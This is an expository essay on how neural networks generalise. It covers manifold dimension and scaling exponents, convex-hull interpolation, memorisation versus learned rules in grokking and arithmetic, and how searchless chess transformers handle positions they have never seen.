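First, a smooth function takes less data to learn. Nearest-neighbour search assumes the answer is constant around each example, whereas a ReLU network fits sloping linear pieces. If the true function bends only gently, the error of a linear piece grows with the square of its width. The error then falls as N^(−2/d), so halving it takes 2^(d/2) times the data. At 13 dimensions that is about 91 times, compared with 8,192 times for nearest-neighbour search. Curved pieces would do better still, although each has more parameters to fit.

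With symmetry, one training example can cover many cases. If a system treats a digit as the same after a shift of up to two pixels in any direction, including diagonally, each training image covers 25 versions. A symmetry with a fixed number of versions can divide the number of examples needed by at most that number, and each further halving still multiplies the number needed by 2^d. A symmetry helps more if it removes a whole dimension of variation, as ignoring rotation by any angle does.

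The largest reductions in training data come from learning parts separately. Suppose pictures vary in shape, colour, size and position, with 20 possible values of each. There are 160,000 combinations but only 80 values. A system that learns each attribute on its own needs examples of the 80 values, and can then handle combinations that were not in its training data.

Sharma and Kaplan tested a version of this idea. They added the outputs of two randomly weighted networks, one with three inputs and the other with six different inputs, and trained new networks of increasing size to imitate the sum. The combined data had roughly as many dimensions as the two parts put together, but as the new networks grew, their loss fell at the rate expected for the six-input part alone. Covering nine dimensions with a grid of spacing 0.1 would take a billion points, while covering three and six dimensions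 separately would take 1,001,000. Sharma and Kaplan varied the number of weights and supplied unlimited fresh examples, so they showed a saving in network size. A similar saving in data is plausible, but they did not measure it.

The saving depends on the answer being a sum of separate parts. A four-digit combination lock offers no such saving, because it opens only when all four digits are correct, and testing each dial separately reveals nothing about the code. Many real tasks probably fall between the two, with mostly independent parts and a few that interact.

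Learning parts separately also doesn't help when a part is missing from the training data. Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, cite an estimate that there are at least 5³⁶ discernible images, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵. That is about 10¹⁸ times the 14 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet still recognise new photographs, so they don't need a near-copy of every possible picture. Tsotsos and Luo argue from a thought experiment that generalisation depends on how well the training data represent each attribute of the domain. If the examples rarely vary in colour, for instance, or in how far an object tilts away from the camera, a network may be unable to compensate.

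### Does the dimension predict how fast networks improve?

As a network or its training set grows, the loss often follows a power law, falling in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of weights or examples and α stays constant over a wide range. Sharma and Kaplan proposed that the manifold's dimension, d, determines α. In their theory, a larger network divides the manifold into smaller pieces and fits a linear function on each. With N pieces, each is about N^(−1/d) wide. The error on a piece grows with the square of its width, and the usual loss functions roughly square that error, so the loss should fall as N^(−4/d), which makes α about 4/d. The loss can fall faster if the function being learned is unusually simple, so 4/d is a lower limit on α.

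Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training "student" networks of many sizes to imitate randomly weighted "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. The dimension they measured in the students' last layer closely matched 4/α. Simple classifiers of small colour photographs also fitted well, but language models did not. The language models' exponent of about 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while direct measurements gave at least 90. This is consistent with the lower limit, but Sharma and Kaplan could not say why the match was so poor. They also measured only about seven dimensions within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, so one number may not describe text at all. An exponent of 0.076 also means that halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights.

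Particle physics allows a cleaner test, because theory gives the exact dimension. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to approximate the calculation of how likely a given collision outcome is. Describing an outcome takes three numbers for each outgoing particle, but conservation of energy and momentum makes four of them redundant, so n outgoing particles give 3n − 4 dimensions.

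As the theory predicts, improvement slowed as the number of particles rose. In nearly all the collisions, the exponent was above the limit of 4/d, often far above it. With four outgoing particles, d is 8 and the limit is 0.5, but the measured exponent was 0.94. Bahl and colleagues trained two small networks on 100 and about 320 examples and used the results to predict, correctly, that reaching a loss of 0.001 would take 17,000 examples. Using the limit instead of the measured exponent would have given 560,000, more than 30 times too many. The dimension therefore gave a safe upper estimate of the data needed, but not an accurate one.

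Results for collisions with only two outgoing particles fell short of the limit. Bahl and colleagues suggest this is because the quantity changes very sharply at some angles, where sloping pieces fit it badly. The theory assumes that the quantity is smooth, and in these cases it may not be smooth enough.

They also tested the effect of symmetry. In one type of collision, four of the outgoing particles were identical gluons, which can be put in 24 orders without changing the physics. A network with this symmetry built in needed less data to reach any given accuracy, but its exponent was about the same as an ordinary network's. This is expected if a symmetry reduces the data needed by a fixed factor. In another type of collision, the specialised network had no clear advantage and was harder to train.

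Inferring a dimension d from an exponent α is riskier. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives d = 2/α, whereas Sharma and Kaplan have d = 4/α, so an exponent of 0.076 would imply about 26 dimensions instead of 53. The paper treats such figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, which seems wise.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, hypothesise that the loss of language models falls with an exponent of about 1/3 mainly because of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The detailed structure of the data would then affect only the number that multiplies the power law. Published fits for Chinchilla, a family of language models, give exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 for the amount of data, on either side of 1/3, but Liu and Gore say the hypothesis needs more testing. If it is right, a falling loss is not evidence that the training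 examples cover the data more finely. Liu and Gore suggest that, once a dataset is large and varied enough, further training steps on the same data might also lower the loss.

### Inside or outside the convex hull

Another definition of coverage counts a new case as covered if it falls inside the convex hull of the training examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that new cases almost never do when the data has more than about 100 dimensions. They count every case outside the hull as extrapolation.

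Balestriero and colleagues start from a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions and about 10¹¹⁵ for 784. Real images don't fill a ball, so they also tested image datasets, using random selections from the 512 features that a trained image network computes for each picture. With 10 features, 95% of MNIST test digits fell inside the hull of the training set, compared with 52% with 20 features and 14% with 30. For ImageNet, the figure was 1% with 30 features. They concluded that today's networks nearly always extrapolate, and that whether a case lies inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will handle it.

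Yousefzadeh got similar results using all the pixels. Every test image in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, lay outside the hull of its training set, but not very far outside. The most distant CIFAR-10 test image was about a quarter of the hull's full width away from it. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation and distinguishes it from leaving the scope of the training set altogether, as when a shoe classifier is given scans of liver tumours.

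A new point can lie outside the convex hull of the training data and still be easy to predict. If the training examples lie on a circle, their convex hull is a polygon with the examples at its corners. A new point on the circle almost always falls just outside this polygon, in the sliver between an edge and the arc. But it also lies between two examples along the circle, and if they are close together, their labels predict its label very well. Balestriero and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The chance of a new point falling inside the hull depended on how many dimensions the curve wound through, not on the curve's own dimension.

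Bonnasse-Gahot replied that the hull should be drawn in the low-dimensional space that the autoencoder found. With eight dimensions or fewer, almost all the test images fell inside it. This is not very surprising, because with tens of thousands of examples nearly everything falls inside the hull in four dimensions and outside it in 784. A 16-dimensional bottleneck was more informative because about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors much better than whether the image was inside the hull. Images far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified even inside the hull, and those close to one were usually classified correctly even outside it.

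Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, and the circle is a case where both descriptions are true. The dispute is then largely about what "interpolation" means, and distance to the training examples is the more useful measure of coverage.

Bonnasse-Gahot takes his result as support for Chollet's account of local generalisation, but a short distance in the last layer does not show that the original inputs were similar. A network that had learned the exact rule for telling even numbers from odd ones could have the same last-layer activity for every even number. An even number a billion times larger than any in training would then be at zero distance from the even training examples. By this measure the network would be interpolating, although it had applied a rule far beyond its data. To test whether a network depends on nearby examples, researchers need a measure of distance that does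 not come from the network's own training.

### Nearest neighbours with unlimited data

Chollet has also argued that, when developers can generate unlimited training data, even a trivial learner with almost no power to generalise could "solve" any video game. The program could store a dense sample of the game's situations with a suitable action for each, then respond to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar one.

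For a simple enough game, he is right in practice too. In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Six numbers describe the situation almost completely: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for each paddle. Dividing each number's range into 20 steps gives 64 million situations, which an ordinary laptop can store. A slightly different ball position usually needs only a slightly different paddle movement, so copying the movement from the nearest stored situation works well.

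Go is much harder for such a program. Even the small 9 by 9 board has about 10³⁸ legal positions, and chess has more. A machine that had stored a trillion of these Go positions every second since the Big Bang would have about one in 240 million of them. Nearby positions are also less helpful than in Pong. A single stone can decide whether a whole group survives, so two boards that differ by one stone may need completely different moves. If similarity means having most stones in the same places, the program would need to store nearly every position, making it a lookup table. A better measure might compare which groups are safe, but working that out is already a large part of playing Go.

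The thought experiment also assumes that the suitable actions are already known. A strong player or a long search has to choose the right move for each stored position, and the program's skill comes from that source.

Chollet's claim therefore holds in principle for any finite game, since unlimited data would eventually include every position. It can't explain how an actual program plays Go or chess well, because no feasible dataset is dense enough for nearest-neighbour search on raw positions. A network might still find useful neighbours by comparing positions on features it has learned, but then the explanation has to include how it learned them.

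When coverage is dense, a tester cannot tell from a high score which procedure produced it. A sufficiently detailed lookup table, a nearest-neighbour program and a program that calculates the ball's path could all play Pong almost perfectly. The tester could tell them apart only in a situation that the stored data do not cover, such as a ball moving twice as fast as in any stored game. The lookup table would have no entry for the new speed. The nearest-neighbour program would move as if for a slower ball and arrive late, while the program that calculates the path would still return the ball if its paddle could move fast enough.

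## Do networks that can memorise also learn rules?

If researchers can't tell from a test score whether a network stores answers or works them out, they can remove the pattern from the training data and see what the network does. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* with CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with one chosen at random, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Then they trained standard image networks with the same settings they had used with the correct labels.

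The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. One network, with about 1.65 million weights, gave the assigned label for 100% of the training photographs but was right on 9.78% of the test photographs, about as many as guessing among ten classes would get. Trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% in training but got about 86% of the test photographs right. Fitting the random labels took only slightly longer than fitting the true ones. Networks could also fit images of pure noise, and a larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

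This undermined the usual explanation of why trained models generalise, which was that they are too limited to fit just anything. One standard measure of that limit, Rademacher complexity, assigns each of n training examples a random value σᵢ of +1 or −1 and asks how closely the best available model h could match them:

R = average over σ of the maximum over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)

A good training score is evidence of a real pattern if even the best model matches random values badly. But if some model matches them all, R is at its maximum of 1, and a good training score doesn't guarantee a real pattern. The random-label results put R close to 1 for these networks. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For MNIST's 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 120,784 weights, which is small by current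 standards.

Another explanation was regularisation, which means techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. But when Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay and random cropping of the images, test accuracy fell only from about 89% to 86%. Most of the networks could also still fit random labels with weight decay switched on.

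The experiment showed that these networks had the capacity to memorise, but not that they memorise when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes the result as a puzzle, because the learning method isn't restricted to simple models, yet it generalises well. A perfect training score also doesn't show how a system will handle new cases. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* points out that a nearest-neighbour program makes no mistakes on its training set and can still do well on new examples.

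### Grokking

Small arithmetic problems let researchers watch a network move from storing answers to computing them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half the table for division modulo 97, a form of clock arithmetic. It learned that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did barely better than guessing until about step 100,000, but got nearly all the answers right by about step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

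Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network by studying one trained on addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

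The trained network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. This places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock.
2. It combines the two numbers with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine. This gives the position of the sum.
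3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.
4. It adds up these scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the network they studied most closely) and picks the c with the highest total.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of the circle. With k = 35 the same answer scores −0.99, so its total falls well below the right answer's. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the network's output, accuracy fell to chance, whereas deleting all the others slightly improved performance.

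The network developed the procedure long before its test score improved. For about the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), it memorised the training pairs and did not use these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, deleting the frequencies increasingly damaged its answers on the training pairs, so it was already relying on the rule for those pairs. It still failed on unseen pairs because the memorised answers remained in the weights and interfered. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, because the rule could produce the same outputs with smaller weights, and test performance rose sharply.

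Networks can find similar procedures for other operations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer learns modular multiplication by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 4 is the remainder of 3⁴, so adding the exponents turns 2 × 4 into 3⁶, whose remainder is 1. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same task. Power and colleagues' networks also failed to learn some rules, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where they did not generalise even when trained on 95% of the table.

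The network that adds modulo 113 has learned a rule, but it is still generalising locally in Chollet's sense. The researchers picked the training pairs at random from the same table as the test pairs, and each number appears as the first term of about 34 training pairs. The network has no symbol for 113, so it cannot take that number as an input. The rule is also a smooth geometric transformation, the kind Chollet says networks learn, although here it solves a discrete problem almost perfectly.

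### How much a language model can store

A language model trains on far more text than it could store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit by training small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to specify, so describing a string took 64 × 11 = 704 bits. With a model that assigns the string probability p, describing it takes −log₂ p bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored about that string. The total saving stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter (roughly, per weight), however many strings the researchers added. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

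Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also found 2 bits per parameter in one case, for a small set of weights added to an existing model, but says the true capacity may be higher. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store about 0.002 bits per token.

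Some of what a model learns from real text is general, so Morris and colleagues counted as memorised only what a reference model, trained on much more text, could not predict. In their example, a model asked for 2¹⁰⁰ doesn't need to have stored the 31-digit answer if it can do the calculation. As the training set grew, memorisation rose until it reached the model's capacity and then fell. Performance on new text got worse as the data approached that capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded it. They suggest this may be because a model without room for each passage has to use what passages have in common.

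It is hard to trace a model's answer to a training document. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. Models trained on very small datasets could reproduce every passage, but those trained on the largest did about as well on passages they had never seen as on their training passages. A word-for-word match therefore does not prove that the model stored the document, because some text is predictable.

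Facts and procedures also need very different amounts of storage. Knowing one country's capital doesn't help with another's, so each fact takes up its own space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. By contrast, *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a transformer with five parameters for adding 10-digit numbers. The transformer got all 10,010 test sums right. Five parameters can't hold a table of some 10²⁰ sums, so the network must be computing them.

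### Addition beyond the training lengths

Chollet uses ordinary addition as evidence that networks don't learn exact rules. Deep Learning with Python says that trained transformers keep making mistakes because they interpolate between sums they have seen, and that continuous transformations are a poor fit for place value and carrying. It also says that language models get only about 70% of sums right unless they run code.

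The five-parameter network is a counterexample to the claim about form, at least for 10-digit numbers. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports another. An AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small language models, which then answered every test sum correctly, at lengths from 1 to 30 digits. The agent had been able to run the models only on sums of up to 12 digits. Ordinary training on the same practice material produced a model that lost accuracy as the numbers grew. As with sorting, a network can contain an exact procedure that ordinary training does not produce.

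The 70% figure is out of date. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right with minimal reasoning and 98.4% with maximal. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for just the answer to sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. All three became much less accurate as the numbers grew. A version of Gemini that could run code did far better, though it occasionally failed to use the code or miscopied its result.

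There are about 8 × 10¹⁹⁹ pairs of 100-digit numbers, so no training set could cover them densely, and the kinds of mistake models make are evidence of how they add. Bie and colleagues traced 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's to two causes. One was misalignment, as when a model adds 555,555 to 1,234,560 instead of 123,456. This looks like a real procedure applied to the wrong columns and is hard to explain as blending similar sums. The other was carrying when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These carrying errors fit Chollet's account better, because a smooth approximation to a sharp threshold would be least reliable near the threshold.

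The carrying errors were often nearly independent of one another. A 75-digit sum typically has 15 columns that add up to 9 or 10, so an error rate of only 2% in each of those columns would make about a quarter of the sums wrong.

A much smaller experiment separates knowing the digit rules from being able to apply them in a new position. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include all 200 combinations of two digits with or without a carry, which is everything long addition requires. The model got 92% of the sums right. When Shintani added a leading zero to each number, writing 049+007 instead of 49+07, the model got 0.08% of the same sums right.

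Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44%, but the model still failed on genuine three-digit sums. It treated the hundreds digit as a sign of whether a carry had occurred, which is all that digit indicates in a sum of two-digit numbers. Shintani also shows why a random held-out test would have missed this failure. Holding back 20% of the two-digit sums still leaves every digit combination in the other 80%, so a program that only copies those combinations scores 100%.

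### Designs that keep the rule

Later work has found ways to extend learned addition to longer numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition, with the answer's digits reversed, did poorly on numbers longer than those in training. When training also included related tasks with longer inputs, the transformers could add longer numbers, often up to the length used in those tasks.

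The most successful design gives the network space to write out its working. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) used a small network that reads one square of an unlimited grid, writes a symbol there, moves to another square and repeats. They trained it on records of a hand-written program doing long addition on the same kind of grid. The records contained each symbol read or written and each move, but the network had to infer the program's internal state, such as whether it was carrying a one.

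Trained on 250 records of decimal sums of at most three digits, Papazov and colleagues' best networks added 5,000-digit numbers without error, the longest they tested. Adding two numbers made entirely of 5,000 nines takes 50,070,010 steps, all of which must be correct. They report that transformers with the best formatting tricks reach about two to seven times their training length, beyond which accuracy soon falls. They also extracted step-by-step programs from their trained networks and proved that these programs add numbers of any length correctly. The proof applies to the networks only if their internal states stay stable over unlimited runs, which tests support but do not prove.

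A 5,000-digit sum is far outside the training distribution, but few of the steps are new. Long addition uses a small number of internal states, and three-digit sums can exercise most of them. Shintani's model had also trained on every digit combination, yet it tied what it learned to particular positions in the text. The grid network applies the same weights in every square, so a rule it learns in one column works in all of them. The developers expected longer numbers and designed the network and its training records for them. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, this makes the result weaker evidence of adaptation, though it still contradicts the claim that gradient descent cannot find an exact algorithm.

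### What decides between storing and computing

One network can learn a rule and memorise its exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test accuracy declined gradually as the proportion of random labels rose. The networks had learned the remaining pattern and memorised the labels that didn't fit it. Dive into Deep Learning cites evidence that networks tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first.

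A network can learn a rule even when it has room to memorise its training data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division. Some small ones answered unseen pairs correctly as soon as they had learned the training pairs, even though they had enough capacity to memorise them all. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They timed how long each network took to memorise an equivalent amount of random data and to generalise on real division. Memorising took about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. That is about 37 epochs at f = 0.1 and about 3,100 at f = 0.5.

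Larger networks therefore memorise the same table much faster. Generalising speeds up less with size, so beyond some size memorising comes first and grokking appears. The network size at which the two times cross was correlated, though imperfectly, with the size at which grokking began. Song and Ye also predicted that for primes above about 168, where the tables are bigger, no size of network would consistently show a delay between memorising and generalising. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried did.

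More training data also favours learning the rule, because memorising then requires storing more, while the rule stays the same size. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when the network had about 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods they tried. Their division network grokked without it, but Nanda and colleagues' networks needed either weight decay or some other regularisation. How numbers are written also matters. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) cites a finding that reversing the digits of the answer reduces the number of examples needed for addition, presumably because the model can then work out each carry before it writes the next digit.

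These influences do not fully explain why training finds a rule that works far beyond the training examples. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty binary addition program that matches the correct one on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct program. Their larger networks had room for the faulty program, and no training example ruled it out. Yet in five of the six larger set-ups for binary addition, training produced a network that passed every test up to 5,000 digits. They attribute this to a bias in gradient descent, combined with their network's design and starting weights, but have not identified the source of that bias.

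## How does a chess network play positions it has never seen?

The networks that learned to add did it by finding a short rule. Chess has no short rule for choosing the best move, and its roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions are far too many for any program to store, yet networks play it well. The game is therefore a good test of what a network can do without a simple rule or a stored answer for every position, and a strong engine can grade every move.

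Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on about 530 million positions, or one legal position in roughly 2 × 10³⁵. This ratio makes a new game seem more unfamiliar than it is, because most legal positions, such as those with several extra queens on each side, would hardly ever arise between players who are trying to win. The number of positions from real games that the training set already contained matters more.

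### Learning from 15 billion graded moves

The team, at Google DeepMind, started with 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess in February 2023. They removed duplicate positions and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest engines, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every remaining position. This produced 15.3 billion grades and would have taken a single computer about 24 years. Each grade is an estimated chance of winning, which the team calculated from Stockfish's evaluation c, in centipawns:

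win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A lead of one pawn (c = 100) gives 59%, and a lead of three pawns gives 75%.

The network receives a position and one legal move, written as a string of symbols, and assigns probabilities to 128 equal bands of winning chance. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move, typically about 30, and picks the one with the highest expected winning chance. The program never examines the opponent's replies, so it does not search.

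The largest network, which has 270 million weights, played 174 games of blitz (chess with only a few minutes per player) against people on Lichess and earned a rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, counting only solutions in which every move was right.

Ruoss and colleagues took their ordinary test positions from 1,000 Lichess games played in the following month. Of about 62,800 different positions, 14.7% were also in the training set, mostly from the first few moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training set. A program that could only look up stored positions would therefore solve at most about 133 of the 10,000 puzzles, apart from lucky guesses.

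The network also has too little room to store its training data. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in small language models. At that rate, the network could store about a billion bits, or 0.06 bits for each of the 15.3 billion grades it was trained on. Each grade is one of 128 bands, which can take up to seven bits to specify.

### With and without search

Ruoss and colleagues compared their networks with Stockfish and with two engines that combine a network with search, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. AlphaZero is an earlier DeepMind program, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the same design. Both learn by playing against themselves, and both use a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game.

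In normal play these engines use Monte Carlo tree search. They follow promising moves and replies, use the value output to assess the positions they reach, and play the move they explored most. Without search, an engine can play the policy's most probable move, or it can assess the position after each legal move and play the move that leads to the best value.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
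|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer, 9 million weights | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| DeepMind transformer, 136 million weights | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million weights | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
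| Leela, value only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

These ratings come from a tournament between the programs and are on a different scale from the 2895 rating against people. The largest transformer finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had graded its training data. The Elo formula predicts that a player that far behind would score about 8.5 out of 100. Search added 440 rating points to Leela's better searchless version and 478 to AlphaZero's, so it finds a good deal that a single pass through a network misses. Comparisons between families of programs are rough because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive.

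Making the network larger may not be enough to close the gap to Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues found that increasing it from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, but roughly doubling it to 270 million added only 40. They think better designs or training methods may be needed.

### The effects of data, depth and design

In smaller experiments, networks with 7 million weights or more overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones. They did not overfit with 100,000 or a million games, and both more data and larger networks generally improved the puzzle scores.

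The variety of training positions mattered as well as their number. In the main experiments, each distinct position was equally likely to appear in training. When Ruoss and colleagues instead drew positions as often as they occur in real games, where the same openings recur, a 9-million-weight network's puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. A drop like this is expected if the network needs examples spread widely over the space of positions. But a network learning general rules would also benefit from variety, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

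Giving Stockfish ten times as long to grade positions made almost no difference to the small network, which solved 84.0% of the puzzles with the quick grades and 83.3% with the slow ones. Errors in the grades apparently did not limit it. Depth helped up to a point. Among networks with the same number of weights, the one with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles and the one with four solved 40.5%, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. More layers allow more sequential steps of calculation, which is one reason to suspect that the networks do more than match patterns on the board.

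Later networks have done better with fewer weights. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a Leela network of 191 million weights that reaches a rating of 2374 when it plays the move its policy ranks first. Playing this way, it uses about one-56th as much computation per turn as DeepMind's largest transformer. The rating rises to 2466 when a program uses the network's value output to compare every legal move.

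DeepMind's transformer treats the board as a line of text, in which the opposite ends of a long diagonal are far apart. Leela's newer network has a component that adjusts to how pieces move and to the position on the board. In a controlled comparison of small networks, this component added 83 points over a basic encoding of the squares. The design does not explain the whole improvement between the large networks, because their training data also differed, with Leela's network learning from games an engine played against itself.

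The strongest engines still use search. Monroe and colleagues report that versions of Leela using the new design with search beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. But *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a higher rating than Leela, 3652 to 3444, on a list for full engines as of 19 April 2026.

### How strong is 2895?

The DeepMind paper was first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" and think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. A rating depends on the opponents, and the same network scored 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Online ratings are also well above ratings from games played at a board, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where players have time to find a refutation.

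Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people do. Strong players who examined its games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single blunder decided the game. Ruoss and colleagues do not work out how much each reason contributes, and they accept that the claim to grandmaster strength holds only against people.

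A second criticism concerns winning positions. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty. Several moves can therefore fall in the highest band, and the network has no record of its plan from the previous move. It may start towards one checkmate, switch to another and never finish. To address this, the team used Stockfish again, so that when it and the network both score the network's top five moves above 99%, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest.

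Part of the network's Lichess rating therefore depends on a search engine, and the paper gives no rating without this help. Stockfish is used only after the network has reached an overwhelming position, so it does not account for how the network got there. It could still have turned some draws into wins, and the size of that effect matters when describing the rating as play "without search".

The missing history causes a smaller problem. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position. The team added a check that gives any move completing a third repetition a winning chance of 50%. The network still can't plan to avoid a repetition several moves ahead. This is a weakness in its play, but it is not evidence that the network memorised its moves.

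Puzzle scores have a different weakness, which is that they can rise while a network gets worse at playing whole games. Miłosz and colleagues trained one of Leela's newer networks further on puzzles alone. This produced the largest tactical gains in their study but lowered the network's playing strength by roughly 260 Elo points. The 95.4% puzzle score is therefore good evidence of success on new positions but poor evidence of overall strength.

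The network learned its skill from Stockfish, an engine that searches. Ruoss and colleagues trained it this way to find out how much of Stockfish's calculation a network could absorb. But the network still has to choose its own moves in positions that Stockfish never graded for it.

### Future moves inside Leela

A network might choose a good move because the position resembles others in which that kind of move worked. It might also work out, within its single pass, what could happen next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for the second process in a Leela policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. This appears to be the Leela network in the table above, although the DeepMind paper describes the network in the table as convolutional, an older design based on sliding filters.

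The network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Every layer updates these lists, and components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. The final score of a move depends only on the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight's move does not involve h4 at all. If the network chose it only because such sacrifices often work, interfering with the information on h4 should make little difference. The researchers tested this with a method called activation patching:

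1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the right move.
2. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that the network no longer favoured that move. They chose changes that had little effect on a much weaker network, since simple rules of thumb would probably miss their importance too.
3. They ran the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered board.
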